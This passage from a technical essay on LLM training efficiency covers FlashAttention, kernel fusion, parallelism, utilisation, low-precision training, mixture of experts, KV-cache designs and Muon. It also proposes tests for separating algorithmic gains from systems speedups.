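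The large matrix multiplications in a Transformer are well above the limit. The biggest one in a GPT-3 layer, applied to 2,048 tokens, takes about 2.5 trillion operations and moves about 1.5 billion bytes, or roughly 1,700 operations per byte.

Most other steps are far below it. An activation function reads a two-byte number, does perhaps ten operations on it and writes two bytes back, or 2.5 operations per byte. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers between steps, has a similarly low ratio. So does softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. These steps account for almost none of the operations but can take a large part of the time.

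Even the matrix multiplications inside attention fall below the limit if the software stores their results in main memory. Attention compares every token with every other by multiplying two short lists of numbers, usually 64 or 128 long. With lists of length d, each comparison takes about 2d operations and produces one two-byte score, so it does at most d operations per byte, well under 295.

### FlashAttention

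Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, found a way to compute attention without storing those scores. Attention gives each token three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. For N tokens, these form three matrices Q, K and V, each with N rows and d columns. Leaving out a scaling constant, attention then computes

S = QKᵀ

A = softmax(S)

O = AV

S contains a score for every pair of tokens, A contains the weights that softmax computes from each row of scores, and O contains the weighted averages of the values. S and A each have N² entries. Standard software writes S to main memory, reads it back to compute A, writes A, and reads that back to compute O. GPT-3 runs 96 copies of attention, called heads, side by side in each layer. For one passage of 2,048 tokens, S takes up about 0.8 billion bytes per layer, and so does A.

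A chip also has a little fast memory right next to its arithmetic units. On an A100 this memory is about ten times as fast as main memory, but each of the chip's 108 processors has only 192 kilobytes of it. FlashAttention keeps S and A entirely within this fast memory by working on small blocks, a technique known as tiling:

1. Load a block of queries, a block of keys and the matching block of values.
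2. Compute the scores for these queries and keys.
3. Turn the scores into weights, multiply them by the values and add the result to a running total.
4. Discard the scores and weights, and go on to the next block.

The third step is the difficult one. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of exponentials over the whole row, and most of the row is still missing at that point. FlashAttention therefore keeps two extra numbers per row: m, the largest score so far, and ℓ, the sum of exponentials so far. When a new block brings scores s and values v, it updates them as follows (in the slightly simpler form that later versions use):

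m′ = max(m, largest new s)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

O′ = e^(m − m′) × O + Σ e^(s − m′) × v

After the last block, O / ℓ is the exact answer. Suppose a row has two scores, 1 and 3, with values 10 and 20, each in its own block. After the first block, m = 1, ℓ = 1 and O = 10. The second block raises m to 3, so the earlier ℓ and O are multiplied by e⁻² ≈ 0.135. Adding the second block's terms, 1 and 20, gives ℓ = 1.135 and O = 21.35. O / ℓ is then 18.8, the same as from computing the softmax all at once.

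The backward pass needs the weights in A again, so standard software saves A. FlashAttention saves only the output and the extra numbers for each row, then recomputes A block by block. Dao and colleagues timed attention for a medium-sized GPT-2 model on an A100. Because of the recomputation, FlashAttention did 13% more operations than the standard method, but it moved a ninth as much data and ran 5.7 times as fast. Its memory use grows in proportion to N instead of N².

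Many earlier methods approximated attention with far fewer operations, but Dao and colleagues point out that many of them were no faster in practice because they ignored the time spent moving data. These methods would rank above FlashAttention by operation count but often below it by measured speed, although some were faster than FlashAttention on sequences longer than about 500 to 1,000 tokens.

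### A new kernel for each chip

The original FlashAttention reached only 25–40% of an A100's peak speed. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) roughly doubled its speed, reaching up to 73% of peak, by dividing the work better among the chip's processors and by removing operations other than matrix multiplication. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second in its matrix units but only 19.5 trillion in its general-purpose ones, so each operation outside the matrix units takes 16 times as long.

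On the H100, the same program reached only 35% of peak speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) rewrote it for that chip. The H100 can compute 3.9 trillion exponentials a second. With d = 128, attention needs one exponential for every 512 matrix operations, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix arithmetic. The new version computes the exponentials for one block while the matrix units work on another. That change raised the speed from 570 trillion to between 620 and 640 trillion operations a second, and the finished program reached 740 trillion, or 75% of peak.

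NVIDIA's next chip, the B200, does matrix arithmetic more than twice as fast as the H100 but computes no more exponentials per clock cycle. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, the exponentials and the matrix arithmetic now each take 1,024 cycles. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the general-purpose units. The polynomial is less accurate than the chip's own exponential, but rounding to 16 bits introduces a much larger error. *FlashAttention-4* also skips the correction by e^(m − m′) unless the largest score has risen substantially. With these changes, it reached 1,613 trillion operations a second, or 71% of peak.

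The best version of FlashAttention for each chip reached 73% of the chip's theoretical peak speed on the A100, 75% on the H100 and 71% on the B200. The percentage hardly changed in three years, although engineers rewrote the program twice and its absolute speed rose sevenfold. FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% on the H100, which suggests roughly what would have happened without the rewrites.

The remaining gains on a given chip may be small. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, report a kernel that is on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on the B200. The kernel is slightly slower in the forward pass when each token attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models.

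### Kernel fusion and compilation

FlashAttention uses kernel fusion, running all of its steps in a single kernel. A kernel normally reads its inputs from main memory, computes, and writes its results back. If three simple steps, such as adding a constant or applying an activation function, run as separate kernels, the chip moves each number to or from main memory six times. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three steps, and writes the result once, which reduces the six transfers to two. Because such steps are memory-bound, fusing them cuts their running time to about a third, with the same arithmetic. Fusion also saves the short delay of launching each extra kernel.

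Compilers, the programs that translate a model's code into kernels, can fuse many simple steps automatically. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) used the compiler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, to fuse such steps and wrote special kernels for the softmax. Fusion saves less in training, because the backward pass needs many of the intermediate results and the kernel still has to write those to memory. A compiler that only merges neighbouring steps would not have produced FlashAttention, which required a different way of computing the softmax.

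Programmers can also leave more of the detailed scheduling to a compiler, though this can make the code slower. FlashAttention-4 is up to 2.7 times as fast on the B200 as a version in Triton, a programming language that works this way. But Stashuk and colleagues wrote their faster kernel in an extended version of Triton, so the gap was not inherent in using the language.

### Splitting a model across chips

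Large models don't fit on one chip. GPT-3's parameters alone take up 350 GB in 16-bit format, and the largest A100 has 80 GB of memory. Training the model on a single V100 would also take about 288 years, according to Narayanan and colleagues. Engineers therefore combine several ways of dividing the work across chips.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different pieces of text. The copies then average their proposed parameter changes over the network so they stay identical.

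In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of each layer. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this with little communication. Part of each layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Megatron-LM* splits the first matrix by columns, so each chip computes complete entries and can apply the activation function to them without data from the other chips. It splits the second matrix by rows, so each chip produces a partial sum, and the chips add these in one exchange over the network. Splitting the first matrix by rows would have required another exchange before the activation function, because applying the function to partial sums and then adding the results gives a different answer. Attention allows a similar split. In total, each layer needs two exchanges in the forward pass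 and two in the backward pass.

In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold successive groups of layers, called stages. The software cuts each batch of text into micro-batches and sends them through the stages one after another, as on an assembly line. The last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch arrives, and the first stage runs out of work before the others. The resulting idle time is

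idle time / useful time = (stages − 1) / micro-batches

With 8 stages and 32 micro-batches, idling adds 22% to the time spent on useful work. Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time by giving each chip several smaller groups of layers from different parts of the model. With v groups per chip, the idle time falls by a factor of v, but the chips send v times as much data between stages. This method raised throughput by up to 10%. They also found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism can halve throughput. Tensor parallelism works best inside one server, where the links between chips are fastest.

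Communication slows training down only if the chips have to stop computing while they wait for data. A step with 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 40 of communication takes 140 milliseconds if one follows the other, but 100 if they overlap completely. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a training system built at ByteDance that overlaps the two as much as possible. The system fetches parameters before the chips need them, and cuts large matrix multiplications into pieces so that the network can carry data for one piece while the chip computes another. When training a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 chips, it reached 55.2% utilisation, 1.34 times that of Megatron-LM.

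Not all of that gain is a systems speedup, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the model and the optimiser. They ran attention in parallel with the rest of the layer instead of before it, restricted attention to a window of nearby tokens, and used an optimiser that tolerates larger batches. These changes alter what the chips compute, although tests showed no loss of accuracy. Of the systems changes, overlapping added 6.2 percentage points and faster kernels added 1.7, in a breakdown on fewer chips that started at 47.7%.

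### How much a faster part speeds up the whole

Published speedups often refer to one part of the computation, and the gain for the whole training run is smaller. If a part takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose attention takes 30% of the time and becomes 3 times as fast. The run then takes 70% + 10% = 80% of the original time, a speedup of 1.25×. Even infinitely fast attention would give only 1 / 0.7, or 1.43×. A second threefold improvement would also be worth less than the first. Attention now takes up only 10 of the remaining 80 parts, so making it 3 times as fast again speeds up the whole by just 1.09×. (Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.)

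Dao's measurements of FlashAttention-2 show the effect on a model with 1.3 billion parameters running on eight A100s. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second per chip.

| Length of text | Standard attention | FlashAttention | FlashAttention-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 |
| 8,000 tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 |

FlashAttention-2 computes attention about twice as fast as the first version, but it sped up training of one model by only 4% on texts of 2,000 tokens and 29% on texts of 8,000. If attention became exactly twice as fast, it had been taking about 7% of training time on the shorter texts and 45% on the longer ones. Compared with standard attention, FlashAttention-2 made training 1.4 times as fast at 2,000 tokens and 3.1 times as fast at 8,000, so a claim such as "FlashAttention makes training 3 times as fast" can be true for one model and badly wrong for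 another.

The size of a speedup also depends on the baseline. The original FlashAttention trained GPT-2 about 3 times as fast as a popular open-source implementation. But it beat the existing speed record for training BERT, an earlier language model, by only 15%, because the record holders had already tuned their software carefully and the BERT runs used shorter texts.

### Reported utilisation from 2019 to 2026

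Published utilisation figures for large runs are hard to compare because developers count operations differently. The table gives each published figure, followed by the share of peak speed that goes to operations the model strictly requires.

| Run | Chips | Published | Required operations only | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 512 V100 | 30% | 23% or less | 16-bit; the 30% is for one chip |
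| GPT-3, 2020 | 10,000 V100 | 20% | 20% | 16-bit |
| Megatron-LM, 2021 | 3,072 A100 | 52% | 39% | 16-bit; published figure includes recomputation |
| PaLM, 2022 | About 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% | 46% | 16-bit |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 12,288 of the A100 generation | 55% | 55% | 16-bit; includes changes to the model |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | Up to 16,000 H100 | 38–43% | 38–43% | 16-bit |
| Llama 4, 2025 | 32,000 H100 | 39% | 39% | 8-bit training, but divided by the 16-bit peak |
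| Beam, 2026 | B300 | 21% | 21% | 18% including slow stretches after restarts |

The two Megatron-LM figures need the largest corrections. Shoeybi and colleagues measured 30% of peak on a single V100. On 512 V100s, each chip delivered 76% as much, or about 23% of peak. They also recomputed intermediate results to save memory. If their operation count includes that extra work, the comparable figure is about 17%.

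Narayanan and colleagues state that their operation count includes recomputation, which repeats the forward pass. They therefore count about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. Excluding the repeated operations lowers their utilization figure from 52% to 39%.

Meta's 39% for Llama 4 would be about 20% by the 8-bit peak, but using the 16-bit peak allows a direct comparison of delivered speed with the other H100 runs. (Low-precision training also raises the question of whether the arithmetic is still the same computation.)

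The way attention is counted can also inflate the percentage. Dao reports 72% for a model with 2.7 billion parameters on long texts, but his formula counts a score for every pair of tokens. A language model needs only about half of these scores, since each token attends only to earlier ones. Counting only those would give roughly 60%. The table omits this result because the test used a single server with eight chips.

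After these corrections, utilisation roughly doubled between the V100 runs of 2019–2020 and the runs of 2021–2022, and has not clearly risen since. Claims that it has barely changed since 2019 usually start from the 30% figure for a single chip, which hides the earlier improvement. Eight runs are weak evidence for any trend, though, especially since the models differ in size and design, and developers who publish such figures may not be typical. The 2021 Megatron-LM and MegaScale figures come from speed tests instead of complete training runs, so they leave out time lost to breakdowns.

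### Why utilisation falls as clusters grow

Chips became faster and clusters larger after 2022. Both changes lower utilisation if the software stays the same, so engineers had to improve the software to keep utilisation flat.

The main problem with larger clusters is that each chip has less work to do between exchanges. Developers can't keep enlarging the batch to compensate, because very large batches can make the model less accurate or slow its learning. Suppose each chip spends 8 seconds on arithmetic for its share of a batch, then about 1 second averaging parameter changes with the other chips, and the two steps can't overlap. Arithmetic takes up 89% of the time. With four times as many chips and the same batch, each chip has only 2 seconds of arithmetic, but the averaging still takes about 1 second, so the share of arithmetic falls to 67%. Another fourfold increase reduces it to 33%.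 Pipelines also become less efficient, because dividing the batch among more copies of the model leaves fewer micro-batches for each.

Narayanan and colleagues measured this effect on a model the size of GPT-3. They kept the batch size fixed and compared their own system with ZeRO-3, which spreads the parameters over all the chips and sends them across the network when a chip needs them.

| Chips | ZeRO-3: speed per chip | ZeRO-3: training time | Their system: speed per chip | Their system: training time |
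|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 144 | 90 days | 153 | 84 days |
| 768 | 88 | 74 days | 149 | 43 days |
| 1,536 | 44 | 74 days | 141 | 23 days |

Speeds are in trillions of operations per second. With ZeRO-3, going from 768 to 1,536 chips saved no time. The paper's own system lost only 8% of its speed per chip as chips were added, so at 1,536 chips it was more than 3 times as fast as ZeRO-3. ZeRO-3 might have done better combined with tensor parallelism, but that combination was not tested.

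Adding chips does not always lower utilisation. When Narayanan and colleagues enlarged the model and the batch as they scaled the cluster from 32 to 3,072 chips, the published utilisation rose from 44% to 52%. Larger models have larger matrices, which keep the arithmetic units busier. Utilisation falls mainly when a developer adds chips to finish the same job sooner.

Breakdowns also become more frequent as clusters grow. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 512 would have a failure every three and a half days, and a cluster of 12,288 every three and a half hours. A single failure can stop the whole run, and a single slow chip holds up all the others, because they have to exchange results at every step. In one production run of several weeks, MegaScale had to repair and restart training more than 100 times. Jiang and colleagues put much of their effort into finding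 faults and restarting quickly, work that helps little on a small cluster.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this situation to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. An outsider who sees the same utilisation two years in a row will attribute all the growth to additional chips. Whether the work that kept utilisation from falling counts as progress depends on the baseline.

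The same essay also gives a rough guess of how much better software could help if the chips and training set-up stayed fixed. The gain could be about 20× over a careless first implementation, and about 3× over one that engineers have already worked on for some months. The 3× guess is plausible, given that better attention alone tripled the training speed in Dao's test with long texts. A 20× gain would require a very poor start, such as utilisation of 2.5% rising to 50%, and even the slowest set-up in Dao's test ran at 23%. The table of large runs can't confirm or rule out either guess, because the chips, models and cluster sizes all change from one row to the next.

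## Cases that fit neither category cleanly

Several of the most valuable changes of the past decade are hard to classify because they alter both what a model computes and how well chips can run it. Other cases are easier. FlashAttention is a systems speedup because it produces the same attention result in less time, with slightly more arithmetic, while the Chinchilla correction counts as an algorithmic change because it lets a developer reach the same loss with fewer operations on any chip.

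### Four tests

Four questions separate the easy cases:

- Same function: does the new version compute the same function as the old one, apart from rounding?
- Operations: does it need fewer operations to reach a fixed result?
- Portability: does the gain survive a move to a different chip?
- Ceiling: is there a fixed upper limit to gains of this kind?

A typical systems speedup computes the same function, saves no operations, depends on the chip and has a ceiling, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. A typical algorithmic change has the opposite answer on all four. (For operation savings, "no known ceiling" is the most one can claim, since some minimum must exist.)

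### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Using a smaller number format doesn't change the calculated operation count, but it raises the peak speed of chips built for that format. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, peak matrix multiplication speed is twice as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit. In 4-bit, it is four times the 16-bit speed on the GB200 and six times on the GB300.

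NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. To fit data into this range, the software divides the numbers into blocks of 16 and stores a scale factor for each block. Suppose the largest number in a block is 12. The scale factor is then 2, and 12 is stored exactly, as 6. A 5 in the same block becomes 2.5, which rounds to 2 or 3, so multiplying by the scale factor gives 4 or 6 instead of 5. A 0.3 becomes 0.15 and rounds to zero.

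Errors of this size can ruin a training run. In NVIDIA's tests, training diverged when every linear layer (the layers that do the large matrix multiplications) used 4 bits. NVIDIA's recipe therefore keeps about 15% of these layers in higher precision. It also applies a Hadamard transform, a pattern of additions and subtractions that spreads one very large number over its neighbours, and scales the parameters in square blocks so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded values. The recipe rounds gradients, which determine how to adjust each parameter, up or down at random. For example, 2.2 has an 80% chance of becoming 2 and a 20% chance of becoming 3, so the average result is still 2.2, whereas ordinary rounding would always give 2.

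With this recipe, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of the loss of an 8-bit run for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did somewhat worse on code, scoring 56.7% against 59.5%.

Whether 4-bit training computes "the same function apart from rounding" depends on how much rounding one will accept. The operations test gives a clearer answer, slightly unfavorable to 4-bit training. NVIDIA also trained a model with 8 billion parameters in MXFP4, an open 4-bit format with coarser scale factors. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens, and so 36% more operations, to match the loss that NVFP4 reached with 1 trillion tokens. At equal token counts, MXFP4 had ended about 2.5% above the loss of 16-bit training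 and NVFP4 about 1.5% above it, so removing one percentage point of the gap took roughly 36% more operations. If removing the remaining 1.5 points took the same proportional increase per point, NVFP4 would need almost 60% more tokens to match 16-bit training. This is a crude extrapolation from a single comparison, and NVIDIA found that returning to 16-bit for the last part of training narrows the gap with less extra computation. Still, a change of format can raise C as well as the peak speed P.

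The Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses a unit that would reverse this conclusion. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) counts a 16-bit operation as 1, an 8-bit operation as 0.5 and a 4-bit operation as 0.25, so moving a multiplication from 16 to 4 bits saves three quarters of an operation.

### From a 4-bit kernel to a 4-bit training run

The speedup shrinks at every step between the chip's specification and a finished model. NVIDIA's *GEMM Profiling Tutorial* gives timings for the matrix multiplications of a 5-billion-parameter model on a B300, the processor in the GB300. The 4-bit kernels alone were 3.48 times as fast as the 16-bit ones, but only 1.98 times as fast when the timing included converting the inputs to 4 bits. Conversion is slow because it requires a Hadamard transform, random rounding and an extra pass through memory to find the largest value. Bigger matrices spread this overhead over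 more arithmetic. For a 15-billion-parameter configuration, NVIDIA's *How to Optimize Transformer-Based Models for Low-Precision Training* gives speedups of 4.01 for the kernels alone and 2.69 with conversion.

The faster matrix multiplications don't speed up attention, normalisation or communication between chips, so the whole run speeds up even less. *Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of about 20% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained in NVFP4 for 4.5 trillion tokens and then finished in 16-bit.

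| What the comparison covers | Model | Speedup over 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of the GB300 | – | 6× |
| Matrix multiplications alone | 5 / 15 billion parameters | 3.5× / 4.0× |
| Matrix multiplications and conversion | 5 / 15 billion parameters | 2.0× / 2.7× |
| Whole training run | 4 billion parameters | 1.2× |

The last row comes from a different model and set-up, so the rows do not form a single series of measurements. Other results vary widely. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) reports a speedup of more than 1.8× for training a 1-billion-parameter model. That test was presumably run on a consumer RTX 5090, because on the B200 the paper's kernels sped up linear layers only at model sizes of about 3 billion parameters and above, reaching 2.5× at 22 billion. In reinforcement learning, *miniTE* (2026) found that standard NVFP4 was about 5% slower than 16-bit,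 while a reworked version that left the backward pass in 16-bit was 1.39 times as fast.

Engineers can recover some of the lost speed by simplifying the recipe. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that dropping the Hadamard transform and moving 16 more layers to 4 bits raised throughput by 21% on one GB200. But simplification can reduce accuracy. The fastest 4-bit version in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* processed 32,500 tokens a second per chip, compared with about 27,000 for two more conservative versions. Its final loss was 2.69% above that of the 16-bit run, while theirs were 0.87% and 1.34% above. The versions also differed in batch set-up, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

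Researchers can also change the model to suit the format. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) describes a Transformer that keeps its internal numbers in a narrow range, so it needs neither the Hadamard transform nor the extra pass through memory. At the largest widths, a single layer ran 3.3 to 3.6 times as fast as an ordinary 16-bit layer. Here an architectural change produces a systems speedup. The model that Fishman and colleagues trained with a 1.2× speedup over the whole run belongs to the same family of architectures.

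Low precision is the case that most clearly fails the portability test. H100s have no 4-bit arithmetic units, so the speedup from 4-bit arithmetic disappears on them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that store most of their parameters in 4 bits but multiply them by 8-bit numbers. This saves memory, but existing chips do it no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that gains from lower precision also have a limit, since no format can use less than one bit.

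### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, in place of one large one. For every token x, a router calculates a weight pᵢ(x) for each expert, picks the k experts with the largest weights and adds up their outputs:

output = Σ pᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer for each token, so only 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters are active at a time. This design clearly changes the function and saves operations. Gundlach and colleagues used a factor of about 2. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report by NVIDIA engineers, cites "order-of-magnitude" cuts in training cost, but comparisons between released models probably also reflect better data and recipes.

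The same sparsity makes the model hard to run. Each expert receives few tokens, so its matrix multiplications are small. The chips must send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then send the results back, and without careful engineering this traffic can take up to 60% of training time. Some experts also get more tokens than others, and the chips holding the less popular ones wait. According to the NVIDIA report, matrix multiplications take about 70% of the time in the largest Llama 3 model, which has no experts, but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3. Faster number formats therefore help less. Switching DeepSeek-V3 from 16-bit to 8-bit on GB200s made training only 1.22 times as fast, although the chips' peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit.

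One can estimate how much of the saving in operations carries over to chip-hours. NVIDIA's engineers trained Qwen3-235B, another mixture-of-experts model, in 16-bit on H100s at 320 trillion useful operations per second per chip, or 32% of peak. Meta's Llama 3.1 runs on the same chip reached 38–43%. If mixture-of-experts halves the operations and lowers utilisation by this much, it reduces chip-hours by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. The true loss of utilisation may be larger, because the Qwen3 figure comes from a speed test on 256 chips in which the software forced an even spread of tokens over the experts. With poorly optimised software, utilisation could fall by more than half, and the model would then need more chip-hours despite using fewer operations.

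Mixture-of-experts models save operations on any chip, but the engineering needed to benefit from that saving differs between chips. When DeepSeek-V3's experts are spread over 64 H100s, the chips have to exchange tokens between eight servers, so NVIDIA's engineers concentrated on overlapping that communication with computation. On GB200 systems, which connect 72 chips by fast links, the CPU that launches the kernels became the bottleneck, and the engineers had to tune different parts of the software.

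### Attention that saves memory

When a Transformer writes text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory so that it need not recompute them. This store is the KV cache. For GPT-3, one token takes up

96 layers × 96 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 MB

and a passage of 2,048 tokens takes up about 9.7 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB between them, of which GPT-3's parameters occupy 350 GB. The remainder has room for 30 such passages.

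Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values. If GPT-3 had 8 groups instead of 96 separate heads, its cache would shrink twelvefold and the same chips could serve 360 passages at once. The chips would still read roughly 640 GB for each round of new tokens, but each round would produce twelve times as many tokens. Latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, instead stores a compressed list of numbers for each token and derives keys and values from it.

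These designs define a different model, and a developer normally has to train the model with them, so they are algorithmic changes by the same-function test. But they are meant to reduce the load on the chip's memory. At ordinary context lengths they don't reduce the operations needed to reach a given loss, and may slightly increase them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the earliest version, with one set of keys and values for all heads, performed worse than ordinary attention, and that grouped-query and latent attention later recovered most of the difference. The essay calls such inventions probably very important but finds no figure for their value.

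Newer designs also save operations, at least on long texts, by compressing groups of tokens and looking up only the relevant ones. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per new token that its predecessor DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, and 10% of the cache, although it has more active parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, partly because it keeps the cache in 4 bits. The first DeepSeek model stored 437 times as much, so a million tokens would take about 390 GB instead of 0.9 GB. The operation saving is hard to define for work on such long texts, because the old design could hardly have done it with any amount of compute.

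The memory saving is fairly portable, because all current AI chips do arithmetic much faster than they fetch data. But it can only increase speed up to a point. In the GPT-3 example with 360 passages, the chips would do about 200 operations per byte. Halving the cache again would push them past the H100's break-even ratio of 295 operations per byte, beyond which arithmetic would limit output however small the cache became.

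### The Muon optimiser

An optimiser decides how to change the parameters after each batch of text. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats the changes to a whole matrix together. Such a matrix typically pushes the model strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others, and Muon makes all the pushes about equally strong. It does so with a short calculation that it repeats five times. *Muon* (2025) gives its coefficients, and its effect on a push of strength s is

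s → 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

If two pushes start with strengths of 1 and 0.1, they end at about 0.70 and 0.71.

This adds work to every step, though little in a large run. For a square matrix of width n, the five rounds take about 30n³ operations, while training on a batch of B tokens takes 6n²B. The overhead is therefore 5n / B, or 0.3% for a width of 4,096 and a batch of 6.3 million tokens. The slowdown can be greater with small batches. In a fine-tuning experiment on a single chip, *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that Muon took up to 1.2 times as long as Adam.

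In return, training takes fewer steps. *Muon* reports that the optimiser reached any given loss with 48–52% of AdamW's operations. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters each needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon to reach a loss of 3.2. Counting operations per step would therefore rank Muon slightly below AdamW, while counting the operations needed to reach a given loss shows a saving of about 2×. These models are fairly small, and the saving might differ at the largest scales, but DeepSeek has since used Muon to train models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

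Muon is almost purely an algorithmic change, but it has two benefits that an operation count doesn't capture. It stores one extra number per parameter where Adam stores two, which frees memory. Its advantage over AdamW also grows with batch size, which helps keep utilisation high in large clusters. However, Muon makes it harder to distribute training, because it needs whole matrices and large training systems divide the optimiser's data among chips. DeepSeek had to design a new way of dividing that data.

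### The Transformer in place of the LSTM

An LSTM reads text one token at a time. It carries a list of numbers, its state h, from each token to the next:

hₜ = f(W xₜ, U hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the current token, and W and U are matrices of parameters. The software can't compute hₜ until it has hₜ₋₁, so a text of 2,048 tokens takes 2,048 steps in sequence. A Transformer has no such state, so during training, when the whole text is already known, each layer can process all the tokens at once.

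By a rough calculation, an LSTM that trains on 32 texts at a time and fetches U from main memory at every step does 64 operations with each two-byte parameter, or 32 per byte. An H100 needs 295 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, so the LSTM can use at most 11% of that speed when multiplying by U. A Transformer training on the same 32 texts applies each parameter to 65,536 tokens at once, which is easily enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. The LSTM's disadvantage is smaller if U fits into the chip's fast memory or if the developer trains on hundreds of texts at once. The multiplications by W can also run for all tokens together.

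The saving in operations that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer doesn't include this parallelism. The saving doesn't depend on the chip and has no known ceiling, whereas parallelism helps only on chips that do arithmetic much faster than they access memory, and it can at most raise utilisation to 100%. The gain from parallelism also disappears when the model generates text, because a Transformer then produces one token at a time, like an LSTM, and must also read a growing cache.

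### Where the tests disagree

The table also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass.

| Case | Same function? | Fewer operations to a fixed result? | Survives a change of chip? | Fixed ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Yes | No, slightly more | Only after a rewrite | Yes |
| Speculative decoding | Yes, in its exact form | No, more | Mostly | Yes |
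| 8-bit and 4-bit training | Nearly | No, often more | Only if the chip supports the format | Yes |
| Grouped-query and latent attention | No | No at ordinary lengths | Mostly | Yes, for speed |
| Mixture of experts | No | Yes, about 2× | The operation saving does | None known |
| Transformer for LSTM | No | Yes, more at larger scale | The operation saving does | Only for parallelism |
| Muon | No | Yes, about 2× | Yes | None known |

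FlashAttention is a typical systems speedup, and Muon is a typical algorithmic improvement. Grouped-query attention is the hardest to classify, because it changes the model like an algorithmic improvement and saves memory like a systems speedup. Mixture of experts and the Transformer both change C and utilisation, u, but mixture of experts lowers u while the Transformer raises it.

Applying the tests takes judgement. There is no natural point at which rounding changes a function into a different one, since 16-bit training is already a rounded version of 32-bit training. FlashAttention-4 replaces some exponentials with a polynomial, and nobody would call the result a new model. Whether a gain is portable depends on whether one means the idea or the program. Computing attention in small blocks has worked on three generations of chips, but the code had to be rewritten for each. Whether a gain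 has a ceiling depends on how broadly one defines the kind of gain, since any single optimiser has a limited benefit but optimisers as a class have no known limit.

Choosing one test as the definition could avoid these disagreements. The operations test is the obvious choice because most published estimates already rely on it. It would sort nearly every row, but it would put grouped-query attention with the kernels and count 4-bit training as a small loss. It would also require rules for how to count a 4-bit operation and what text length to assume. Each category has clear examples, but there is no sharp border between them, so anyone who adds up "algorithmic" gains has to decide where the mixed cases go, and reclassifying a single invention can change the total by a factor of two.

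## Units, double counting and shared credit

Stating the unit of a gain avoids many disputes about how to classify it. A mixture-of-experts model might save 2× in operations but, by the estimate in the previous section, only 1.5× to 1.7× in chip-hours. Both figures can be correct, and we can report them without first deciding what kind of improvement it is.

### Operations, chip-hours and money

Writers on AI efficiency use three units, and each covers a different part of the cost identity, cost = C / (P × u) × p. The table shows which changes each unit measures. Number format has its own column because a developer can switch to a faster format without buying new chips.

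| Unit | Formula | Fewer operations (C) | Higher utilisation (u) | Faster number format | Faster chip (P) | Lower chip price (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | C | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Chip-hours on a fixed chip | C / (P × u) | Yes | Yes | If the chip supports it | No | No |
| Money | p × C / (P × u) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

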